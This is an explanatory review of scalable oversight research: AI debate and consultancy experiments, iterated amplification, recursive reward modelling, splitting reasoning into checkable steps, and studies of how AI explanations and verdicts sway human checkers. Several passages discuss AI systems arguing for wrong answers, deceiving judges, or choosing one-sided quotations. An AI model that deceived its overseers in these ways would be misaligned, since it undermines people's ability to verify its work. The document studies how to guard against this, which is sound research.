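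They measure judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right solutions and a score for recognising wrong ones. A judge that approves everything can have high accuracy but not a high macro-F1. If 70 percent of solutions are right, its accuracy is 70 percent but its macro-F1 is only 41. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself.

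| Debater / judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

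In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unassisted judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. The debater was better at solving the problems in all five pairs, so that alone wasn't enough. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs can only suggest a rule. Their two conditions always occurred together, so the experiment can't show whether one would be enough.

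Rebuttals made no measurable difference. The critic's opening statement produced all the gain, so on these tasks a written critique would have helped judges as much as a debate. This fits the idea that judges benefit from having a checkable fault pointed out. The result doesn't show that people can do without rebuttals, particularly when a critic is trying to mislead them.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), by Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, Jackson Kaunismaa and Arjun Panickssery, proposes scoring procedures such as debate by how much better an AI does when it tells the truth than when it deceives. A judge who accepts everything from an AI that is right 90 percent of the time is 90 percent accurate, but scores zero on this measure because a lie would have worked just as well. In the COVID-19 experiment, consultants persuaded the judge in 84 percent of sessions when they argued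 for the truth and 63 percent when they didn't, a difference of 21 points. For debaters, the figures were 70 and 30 percent, a difference of 40 points. The difference matters most when the verdicts serve as a training reward, because it determines how much more the AI is rewarded for honesty than for deception.

### What human judges gained, and over what

In the experiments where debate had a clear measured benefit, people did best when they could rely on some of the evidence without having to trust either debater.

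| Study | Debaters | Evidence for the judge | Right without help (%) | Right after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Verified quotations | 60 | 88 |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations | About 50 | 84 |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Cited sources | 63 | 70 |
| Carro and colleagues, three groups combined | Claude Opus 4.5 | Debaters' claims only | 48 | 59 |

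The table can't prove that verified evidence was the cause, because the studies differ in too many other ways. For example, reading questions may be easier to settle by quotation than scientific ones. But the order makes sense, because a judge who can't check anything has to decide which side sounds more believable. Judges had the lowest final accuracy with the strongest debater in the table, so better debaters don't seem to make up for a lack of checkable evidence.

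Debate's gains over consultancy are convincing for human debaters, for the persuasive models that Khan's team used, and for mainstream judges of COVID-19 claims. There was no gain with GPT-4 in 2023, and the gain in the 2026 study is uncertain. In all of these comparisons, the consultant argues for the wrong answer about half the time. The results therefore support using debate when there is real doubt about whether an AI is honest, but they are much weaker evidence for using it with an assistant that is usually right.

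Neither these experiments nor the one-turn debates that Recchia's team tested show that people who read a debate are more accurate than the AI's own answers. The results on questions about unfamiliar science suggest that people can be far less accurate. Five commercial models, all of which the team considered weaker than the debater, each got between 85 and 93 percent right without help. A person who had asked one of them would have been far more accurate than the people who read a debate. Asking a model doesn't help someone who suspects that the AI is lying, but these results are a good reason to measure the AI's own accuracy before replacing its answer with a judge's verdict.

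## Splitting the reasoning into parts a person can check

Decomposition covers every line of an argument, whereas a debate leads the judge down one line to a single disputed point. Someone splits the question or the argument into parts, people or AI systems deal with each part separately, and someone combines the results. The engineer might split the pump solution into four questions: how often each pump fails, whether the pumps share any part, what the safety rule requires, and whether the arithmetic is right. She could answer each in a few minutes. Answering the second question exposes the fault in step 7, provided someone thought to ask it.

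### Training a model on combined answers

Iterated amplification uses decomposition to train a model on questions too hard for any person to answer or judge alone. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a loop.

1. A person receives a hard question and puts subquestions to copies of the model.
2. She combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
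3. Training adjusts the model to give that combined answer directly, without the person.
4. She takes new questions, now with better copies to help her.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only what she could have answered alone, and the model learns to copy those answers. She can then delegate simple questions to copies of the model, which lets her answer slightly harder ones, and the model learns those answers too. As long as the person and the copies together do better than one copy, the model can learn from them. To save human time, a second model learns to predict how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it generates most of the training data. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification, because the model learns by imitating the person and the copies working together.

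One of the experiments shows how the loop builds up ability. A table gives the place to which each of 64 items moves in one step, and the question is where item x ends up after 32 steps. The team asks one copy where x is after 16 steps, then asks another where an item starting from that place ends up after 16 more:

σ³²(x) = σ¹⁶(σ¹⁶(x))

Here σ stands for one step. With a model that can do 16 steps, the team can do 32. Once the model learns to do 32 by itself, the team can do more than 32.

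The model learned this and four other toy tasks almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. But a short computer program, rather than a person, split the tasks, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results give no evidence about whether people can split realistic questions. Their only example of such a question is how to choose between two designs for a public transport system. The person asks about usefulness, cost and risks, each of which is split further, and then decides how to weigh the answers. They argue that the split doesn't have to be efficient, because the model can learn as long as splitting gives even slightly better answers than a single copy of the model would.

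Mistakes in subanswers also carry over into the answers that depend on them. If an answer depends on five subanswers, each right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, all five are right only 77 percent of the time. This is why, in the experiments, the team's accuracy at each level of difficulty was slightly below the model's accuracy at the next easier level.

### Splitting the evaluation instead of the answer

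Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). This method also gives the person AI helpers, but they help her evaluate an answer that another AI has already produced. Her ratings train a reward model, which is then used to train the AI that produces the answers. Once trained, that AI can help her evaluate the work of the next one.

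Their example is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading each novel takes too long, so one helper summarises the plot, another checks the grammar, and another describes how the characters develop. Each helper's job is narrower than writing a novel, so the helper should be easier to train and check. For the pump solution, one helper might list the parts the pumps share and another might redo the arithmetic before the engineer rates the solution.

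In iterated amplification as described above, the model learns to give answers that the person and her helpers put together. In recursive reward modelling, the model can find an answer that none of them would have thought of, as long as they can recognise that it is good. Recursive reward modelling therefore relies more on answers being easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike and colleagues still consider it a form of iterated amplification, with ratings in place of imitation.

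They also warn that the split has to cover everything that matters. Suppose the helpers report on plot, grammar and character, but nobody asks whether the novel copies an existing one. Training then does nothing to discourage copying, and may encourage it if copied novels have better plots. They suggest having one AI propose the split and another look for what the split leaves out. They leave open whether small mistakes by the helpers grow into larger ones as the process repeats.

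### Twenty steps, one of them wrong

In an invented example, a proof has 20 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge catches the error half the time when she reads the proof once from beginning to end, and 90 percent of the time when she checks each step separately.

Checking separately also gives her 20 chances to object to something sound. Suppose she wrongly flags 2 percent of sound steps, independently of one another, and rejects any proof with a flagged step. The chance that she rejects an entirely sound proof is

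1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

She rejects a third of the sound proofs. To reject only one in twenty, she could wrongly flag no more than about one sound step in 400.

Having a second judge check the flagged steps greatly reduces the number of sound proofs rejected, under favourable assumptions. Suppose the second judge has the same error rates as the first and makes mistakes independently, and a proof fails only if both judges object to the same step. A sound step then fails with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and a sound proof with probability 1 − 0.9996²⁰, or about 0.8 percent. But the second judge also clears one bad step in ten by mistake, so the pair catches only 81 percent of bad steps. The extra work is small, since a sound proof has an average of 0.4 flagged steps and a flawed one has about 1.3.

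The assumption that the judges err independently is doubtful, because a sound step that confuses one judge may well confuse another. The last row of the table instead assumes that the second judge upholds half of the false flags. The table covers 1,000 proofs, 100 of them flawed, and assumes that a single read-through wrongly rejects 5 percent of the sound ones.

| Method | Flawed proofs rejected (of 100) | Sound proofs rejected (of 900) |
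|---|---|---|
| One read-through | 50 | 45 |
| Every step, one judge | 93 | 299 |
| Second look, independent mistakes | 81 | 7 |
| Second look, half of false flags upheld | 84 | 164 |

The second row shows 93 rather than 90 because the judge sometimes misses the bad step but still rejects the proof after wrongly flagging a sound one. With one judge per step, three in four rejections are mistakes. If most proofs are sound, false alarms matter at least as much as the catch rate.

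Rechecking flagged steps can't catch an error that the first check missed. If two judges instead each checked every step, and either could reject the proof, they would catch 99 percent of bad steps but also reject 55 percent of sound proofs.

### What people have managed with the parts

Real judges may be much less accurate on single steps than this example assumes. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organisation Ought tested people who each saw only one step of an argument. Its staff wrote clearly true or clearly false claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews, then supported each claim with subclaims and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. Another staff member added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Some participants judged whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim, and others judged whether the quotations supported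 a subclaim. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step did.

The analysis covers 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. The method's settings determine how to combine several people's judgments of a step and how confident the result must be. At its best settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, but Ought chose those settings after seeing the data. Under another reasonable choice, the method classified 59 percent of claims correctly, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The main cause was that people gave widely different probabilities for the same step.

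The experiment also has no result for judges who saw the full two-level argument in one piece, so it can't show whether splitting helped. The nearest comparison is a simpler version in which one judge saw the claim with supporting and opposing quotations but no subclaims. The judge accepted 9 true claims and 2 false ones, practically the same result.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used decomposition to train models from the GPT-3 family to summarise books. These models could read only about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time. The team cut each book into sections. The model summarised each section, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Human raters compared two summaries of the same short input, so they never had to read the book. Ratings from people who had read whole books would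 have cost over 50 times as much each.

About 5 percent of the summaries matched the quality of human ones. Many left out important details or missed the broader context. Newer models can read a whole novel at once, so they don't need this method to summarize one. The method still makes a summary easier to check, because a judge who doubts a statement in it can trace that statement through the lower-level summaries to a passage in the book.

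The clearest benefit to people is in programming. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 30 programmers, 11 of them experts, to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for competition problems. In the assisted condition, GPT-4 had first reorganised the program into smaller functions, each with a description of its purpose, while trying to keep the program's behaviour the same. The bug was usually still there, but in a smaller piece of code.

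| | Programs repaired, original version (%) | Programs repaired, split version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0 | 63.3 |
| Experts | 56.7 | 90.0 |

Non-experts with the split version did slightly better than experts without it. They took 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach programs that passed 68 percent of the tests on average. Splitting helped little on easy problems. The study took 177 hours of human work.

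Not every split helped this much. Mechanically turning each loop and each condition into a separate function was less useful. To find better splits, the team measured what they call assistive value:

η = ∫₀ᵀ s(t) dt

where s(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after a person has worked on it for time t. A split scores highly if people repair the program early and thoroughly. GPT-4 saw a few examples of better and worse splits, with the programmers' comments, and learned to pick the better of two 78 percent of the time. People who compared two splits without attempting the repair picked the better one 49.5 percent of the time, no better than chance. Whoever designs a split should therefore try it on judges before trusting it.

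These results concern repairing programs, not judging whether they are correct. Since every program was faulty, the experiment couldn't measure how often splitting leads people to reject sound work, the main drawback in the proof example. Wen and colleagues also did not test the kind of subtle errors people tend to overlook. Still, their participants improved greatly, whereas Ought's struggled. One likely reason is that the programmers could see the whole program and run tests on it, while Ought's judges saw only a fragment.

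More recent human studies have examined how to display reasoning to one reader. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compares interfaces for finding errors in multi-step solutions. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants used a diagnostic tool to judge whether each of two pieces of AI reasoning was correct, locate the errors and explain their causes. Neither study tests whether separate checks work better than one overall check that takes the same time.

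### When small checks can certify what one large check can't

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, approach that question mathematically. In their model, a person questions an AI about a fixed claim and runs a check on each reply. She rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks have passed. Three numbers describe each check:

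- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that she carries it out correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest AI gives her an adequate reply.

If these numbers are the same for all n checks, then

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (ac)ⁿ

Both bounds fall as n grows, so a limit on false acceptances sets the minimum length of a review, and a limit on false rejections sets the maximum. A review is certified if its bounds meet both limits, but sometimes no length satisfies both.

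In one worked example, an AI claims that multiplying two 20-by-20 tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. A person can check this by doing the whole multiplication and comparing the results, or by picking a random list of zeros and ones, t, and checking whether A(Bt) equals Ct. The second method takes far less arithmetic, and if C is wrong anywhere, it reveals the error at least half the time. The person has the same total budget of effort for either method and may use the same exact calculator.

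| | False claim accepted, at most (%) | True claim accepted, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Required | 5.0 | 90.0 |
| One full multiplication | 6.2 | 93.8 |
| Five small checks | 3.3 | 91.1 |

The full multiplication would be conclusive if the person made no mistakes. But in the model, she has a 6.2 percent chance of making a mistake, and in the worst case every mistake lets a false claim through. Five small checks meet both requirements because a false claim has to pass all of them.

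The result depends on how reliability varies with effort and expertise, for which Zhang and colleagues assume

c = f(e, ξ) × exp(−ℓ / r(ξ))

Here e is the effort spent on the check, ξ is the person's expertise and access to tools, and ℓ is the cognitive load, meaning how much she has to read and keep in mind. More effort or expertise never lowers f, and more expertise never lowers r, so load hinders an expert less.

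The example assumes a load of 0.20 for the full multiplication and at most 0.014 for each small check. If the full multiplication had a load of 0.10, it would meet both requirements too. The example also assumes an f that reaches its maximum at a fifth of the budget, so dividing the effort among five checks doesn't make any of them less reliable. With a different f, each small check would be less reliable, and an expert might do just as well with one overall check. The mathematics shows that small checks can work better than one overall check, but nobody has measured whether people's loads and error rates fall in the range where they do.

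The example also favors decomposition because each small check tests the whole of C, whereas checking one step of a proof tests only that step. A judge who picks steps at random from the 20-step proof has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the bad one with each check. Even if she never made a mistake, 59 random checks would have to pass before the chance of accepting a flawed proof fell below 5 percent. Checking all 20 steps once would be quicker and would certainly find the flaw. Zhang and colleagues find the same for a conference timetable with 100 requirements. If the person carries out each check correctly 90 percent of the time, 332 random checks would have to pass.

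The guarantees also require c to hold whatever the AI says, even when its replies are accurate but confusing. An average success rate from an experiment wouldn't establish that. No people took part in the study. In a looser simulation without prescribed checks, Claude Haiku 4.5 stood in as the judge and questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67 percent of Sonnet's right first answers and 15 percent of its wrong ones without any change. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25 percent of the right ones and 32 percent of the wrong ones. Splitting an argument helps only if the judge can assess the parts, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

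### What gets lost between the parts

All these methods assume that good judgments of the parts add up to a good judgment of the whole. The pump solution shows how this assumption can fail. A judge who sees only step 7 and the one before it will find nothing wrong, because the shared power supply is mentioned only in the engineer's question, not in the solution.

Ought's judges had the same trouble. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which made them sound like teenagers. The full review makes clear that they are adults, but the evidence is scattered, and no quotation short enough for the experiment could correct that impression. Summaries of parts can also lose context. A summary of Barack Obama's memoir by one of Wu's models mentions a woman named Laura who has breast cancer, without explaining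 how she relates to the story.

The obvious remedy is to show more context. Wu and colleagues gave the model its summaries of earlier sections along with each new one. The automated checker in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) receives the original problem and all the other steps, but judges each step only by whether it follows from the problem and the steps before it. It also joins very short steps. An AI can process all this with little compute, but a person who has to read the whole solution before judging each step loses most of the time that splitting was supposed to save. A compromise that takes less time is to show the person the original question and the assumptions with every step.

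The split can be wrong. If nobody asks whether the pumps share a part, the verdict can be wrong even when every answer is correct. In another of Ought's examples, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but the reviewer was pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked the gap, and the opposing side couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under one setting and found that missing evidence had contributed to eight of them.

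An AI that rewrites an argument as separate steps can fill such gaps or hide them. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) instructs a model to put one calculation, factual claim or deduction in each step and to write out any unstated assumption, but not to add new reasoning. These demands are in tension, because writing out an assumption means deciding what the original meant. If the rewritten version is sounder than the original, the judge may approve reasoning that the first AI never gave. Wen's team could test whether a reorganised program still behaved like the original, but there is no comparable test for an argument in ordinary language.

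A judge may correctly flag a solution as wrong but point to the wrong step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that in the usual step-by-step check, the judge asks whether each step follows from the ones already accepted. If an early mistake looks plausible, the judge may accept it and object only later, when its consequences conflict with something else. That late objection is enough to reject the solution, but not to repair it or to teach a model which step was wrong.

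Some faults are spread across many steps, so checking each step separately can miss them. Twenty steps might each round a figure by a tenth of a percentage point, which any judge would accept, and together move the result by two points. Ought describes a film review that conveys its approval through a whole paragraph of description, though no single sentence conveys much by itself. The ten studies described earlier are a more serious case. They share one doubtful assumption, but each would pass a separate check.

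A good split can make such faults easier to see if the judge also looks at how the parts fit together. One program in Wen's study dealt with a row of doors. The split version had one function for the row and another for a single door, which made it obvious that the program treated each door separately. But the doors in the problem affected one another, so programmers could spot the mistake before reading any details.

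It therefore seems wise to have someone judge the whole answer after others have checked its parts, and look specifically for anything the split left out. The AI that wrote the answer is a poor choice for this. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that reasoning models often correct a mistake within a few steps of making it. But it cites earlier research that found that when models review a finished solution, they mostly repeat their original answer, right or wrong.

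## Choosing what the person sees

An assistant that has examined the pump solution could show the engineer everything it found and concluded, or only part of it. The choice affects how much checking she does herself.

| What the assistant shows | Example | How it can help | How it can replace her judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | Pages about pump reliability | She gets sources she didn't know about | She looks only where the AI looked |
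| Selected quotations | The sentence about the shared power supply | She can check it in seconds | She never sees what the AI left out |
| Reasoning | Why step 7 needs independence | She sees why the quotation matters | She accepts a fluent argument without testing it |
| Verdict | "The solution is wrong" | She knows to look harder | She copies it |
| Confidence | "85 percent" | She knows how far to trust the verdict | She stops looking when the figure is high |

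The engineer has to work out for herself what follows from a quotation. Giving her a verdict instead saves time when the AI is right but misleads her when it is wrong.

### Why explanations often don't help

Explanations should help people tell good advice from bad, because bad advice should come with bad reasons. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,626 people in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Earlier studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate, but the team noticed that the AI alone did even better in those studies. So they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate: deciding whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review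 or a short argument for the answer.

On all three tasks, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, people scored 82 percent alone, the AI scored 84, and people with the AI scored 89. When people also saw an explanation, they scored 88. Explanations made no significant difference on any of the three tasks.

These totals combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by five points when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants, who learned the right answer after every question, came to rely less on an AI they had seen make obvious errors. Highlights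 chosen by a human expert worked no better than the AI's own. The team also tried arguing for the second-best answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall.

Two members of that team, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argued in 2023 that an explanation helps only when it makes the answer easier to verify. An objection that points to the sentence about the shared power supply does this, because the engineer can confirm it without trusting the assistant. If instead the assistant tells her that engineers normally treat separate pumps as independent, she has a reason to believe the solution but no way to check whether it holds for these pumps. Similarly, highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the AI, but a person still has to read the review to check whether it is positive.

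### The evidence or the argument

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared showing people an AI's explanation with showing them the evidence behind it. Eighty people each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims using Wikipedia and had made them hard to check. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a third saw a short explanation from GPT-3.5 with a verdict on whether the claim was true, and a fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. A fifth saw two explanations, one for the claim and one against it. GPT-3.5 worked from the same ten passages, and the verdicts in its single explanations were right 78 percent of the time.

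| What people saw | Right where the single explanation was right (%) | Right where it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| One explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and one explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73 | 56 |

Overall, people scored 73 percent with the passages and 74 percent with the explanation, compared with 59 percent without help. They took two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation. But when the explanation was wrong, people who saw it did significantly worse than those who had no help, which total accuracy and speed don't show.

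Adding the passages to the explanation didn't reliably solve this. When the AI was wrong, people were right 43 percent of the time instead of 35, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet they spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, and most said they had based their decision on the passages. Showing evidence next to a verdict doesn't seem to cancel the verdict's influence, though with 16 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

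The two-sided explanations, which amount to a one-turn debate, prevented the over-reliance but lowered accuracy by 14 points where the single explanation was right. People had to choose between two fluent arguments, and GPT-3.5 could make a false claim sound well supported. People who saw a single, wrong explanation and rejected it had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so this check may no longer work well.

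### Dividing the sentences between people and AI

The most detailed comparison of displays is in Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). People checked 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label was the reference answer.

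The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the majority verdict of the rest. The team used the share of those remaining outputs that agreed with the majority as the AI's confidence.

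In the first wave, 475 people recruited online checked the sentences without the assistant. Individual ratings were right 75.1 percent of the time. A majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6 percent of the time (84.7 in the paper's appendix). The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time overall, but only 60.5 percent of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or less. The human majority was right on 71.3 percent of those sentences.

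Using people's verdicts on those 280 sentences and the AI's on all the others gave 89.3 percent, better than either alone. People judged about 200 of the 280 correctly and the AI about 169, and this difference of about 30 accounts for the whole gain over the AI alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 62 percent cut-off because it was among the best for these same sentences, so the result may be slightly too high. They acknowledge that they had no separate data for choosing it.

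### Nine displays compared

The team then tested whether the assistant could help people on the cases where it was unreliable. They divided a new round of raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection from the assistant's output. The results below compare each display with unaided checking on the same 280 sentences.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
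|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Higher | No clear change |
| Reasoning or confidence, but no verdict (two displays) | Higher | Lower, possibly by chance |
| Verdict only | Higher | Lower, possibly by chance |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
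| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Only search results with quotations significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3 percent unaided to 73.3 percent. (One of the paper's charts gives the unaided figure as 69.3, but 67.3 fits the detailed results.) When the AI was right, people's accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0 percent, compared with 61.5 percent unaided, a difference that could be due to chance.

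Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the quotations raised accuracy to 86 percent where the AI was right. But overall accuracy with this display was only 69.8 percent, which implies that people scored about 45 percent where the AI was wrong, worse than chance. The confidence figure didn't prevent this, even though it was always low or middling on these sentences and matched the AI's real accuracy fairly well.

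In these conditions, reasoning that people could follow claim by claim helped them where the AI was right, but showing it together with the verdict made them do worse where the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues cite He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), who found that laying out an AI's decision process in several steps can reduce blind acceptance but may also lead people to reject good advice. Anyone testing an interactive explanation or a highlighted chain of reasoning should look for both effects. A display that draws attention to doubtful steps could help people find more errors but also make them distrust sound work.

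An AI can draw a bad conclusion from good evidence, so quotations may help even when its verdict is wrong. Jain and colleagues note as a limitation that they sorted the cases by the final verdict, not by the quality of the evidence. Their result doesn't show that quotations are safe when the search went wrong, or when an assistant deliberately picks quotations that favour one side.

The overall benefit of quotations is also less certain than its p-value of 0.023 suggests, because the team compared nine displays with the same unaided group. If none of the displays had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of at least one p-value that low. The experiment by Si's team found a similar pattern, which makes a fluke less likely.

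All nine displays made people slower, and showing only search results slowed them most. Offering raters a bonus worth an hour's pay for being at least 80 percent accurate didn't reduce their over-reliance on the AI's verdict, so carelessness probably doesn't fully explain it.

### What changed as raters gained practice

The team showed search results and quotations again, this time to 264 people, to collect enough ratings for majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences. Using the majority's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised total accuracy from 89.3 to 91.3 percent, the paper's best result.

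But people from the earlier experiments could take part in this one, so many participants may have had more practice than the unaided raters in the first wave. In a third wave with the same pool, unaided individuals scored 74.1 percent on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3 in the second and almost as high as the 75.1 percent that individuals scored with quotations in the repeat. Practice could therefore account for much of the rise to 91.3 percent, a possibility that Jain and colleagues mention.

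The third wave compared unaided and assisted raters at about the same time. The totals below use majority votes on the 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest.

| What people saw in the third wave | Total accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3 |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5 |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 89.3 |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9 |

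Dividing the sentences between people and AI still worked, but help from the assistant no longer added anything. Showing raters the assistant's complete output lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent (p = 0.004). Practised raters may have learned to find the useful pages themselves, so the assistant mainly added its conclusions.

### When a verdict is worth showing

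A display that misleads people on the AI's mistakes could still be worth using if the AI makes few of them. Suppose the AI is right on a share a of the cases. If people score R where it is right and W where it is wrong, then

accuracy = aR + (1 − a)W

In the second wave, people who saw search results and quotations were correct 79.3% of the time when the AI was right and 64.0% of the time when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict changed these figures to 86% and about 45%. The two displays give equal accuracy when the AI is right about 74% of the time. If the AI is right more often than that, people do better when they also see its reasoning and verdict.

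However, once the AI is right more than about 76 percent of the time, accepting all its verdicts is more accurate than using either display, so showing the verdict is best only between 74 and 76 percent. The same calculation with the figures from Si's team for passages and a single explanation gives a range of 70 to 73 percent. If only average accuracy matters, having a person judge the case with the AI's verdict in view is almost never the best choice.

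This calculation assumes that R and W stay the same as the AI gets better or worse, which is unlikely to be exactly true. It also leaves out time and other reasons for involving a person. But it fits what Jain and colleagues found when they varied the display with the AI's confidence. They saw no improvement, probably because the AI alone did better than assisted people on the cases where the fuller displays worked best.

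### Answering before the AI does

If a tool has to show the AI's verdict, it can first require the person to make an initial decision. This is a common cognitive forcing function, an interface feature that makes people think before accepting advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that the features they tested reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, and that people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most. But people tended to like and trust the designs less when they performed better with them, so a tool that works this way may be unpopular with the people who need it most.

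Recording a judgment before seeing an AI's answer doesn't guarantee that the answer won't sway people. In the second experiment by Recchia's team, people recorded how likely each answer was before reading GPT-4's answer, and they still became more confident in its mistakes.

A verdict can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could decline to answer hard questions. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to AI almost never declined, whether they asked for its advice or saw it without asking. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, yet were nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made them decline more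 often, though still far less than people without AI.

The advice in these experiments was always wrong, so they show little about accuracy with an ordinary assistant. But they give a reason to let judges record "can't tell" before they see any AI verdict. An engineer who can't tell whether the pumps share a part should withhold approval, and she may be less likely to do so after seeing a confident answer.

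### Agreement that adds nothing

The value of an assistant's agreement depends on where the assistant got its information. Suppose the engineer reads a data sheet and concludes that there is an 80 percent chance, or odds of 4 to 1, that the pumps are independent. The assistant also says 80 percent. If it relied on separate evidence of equal strength, and the engineer had no prior reason to lean either way, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. If it read the same data sheet, the chance is still 80 percent. Judges often treat an assistant's agreement as confirmation, but doing so in the second case counts the data sheet twice.

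Researchers call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that extra information never hurts a perfectly rational decision-maker on average, but can hurt one who treats overlapping information as separate. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), Kong, Lyu and colleagues work out when the harm occurs.

In their model, the person and the AI each hold some pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. Four numbers describe the situation:

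- τ_H is the strength of the person's evidence.
- τ_A is the strength of the AI's evidence.
- λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.
- β is her trust in the AI, where 1 means that she doesn't discount what it tells her.

Someone with evidence of strength τ is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the person ignores the overlap completely, the AI makes her less accurate than she would be alone when

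τ_A < τ_H × (β + 2λ − 2) / β

The right-hand side is positive only if λ is greater than 1 − β/2. With full trust, the AI can make her less accurate only if more than half of its evidence overlaps with hers. If 90 percent overlaps, any AI with less than 80 percent of her strength makes her less accurate. For a person who is right 76 percent of the time alone, that threshold is an AI that is right about 74 percent of the time.

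In this example, accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, even in the worst case. The unjustified confidence is probably the greater danger for someone checking AI work. An engineer who is 94 percent sure when she should be 80 percent sure may stop checking too early.

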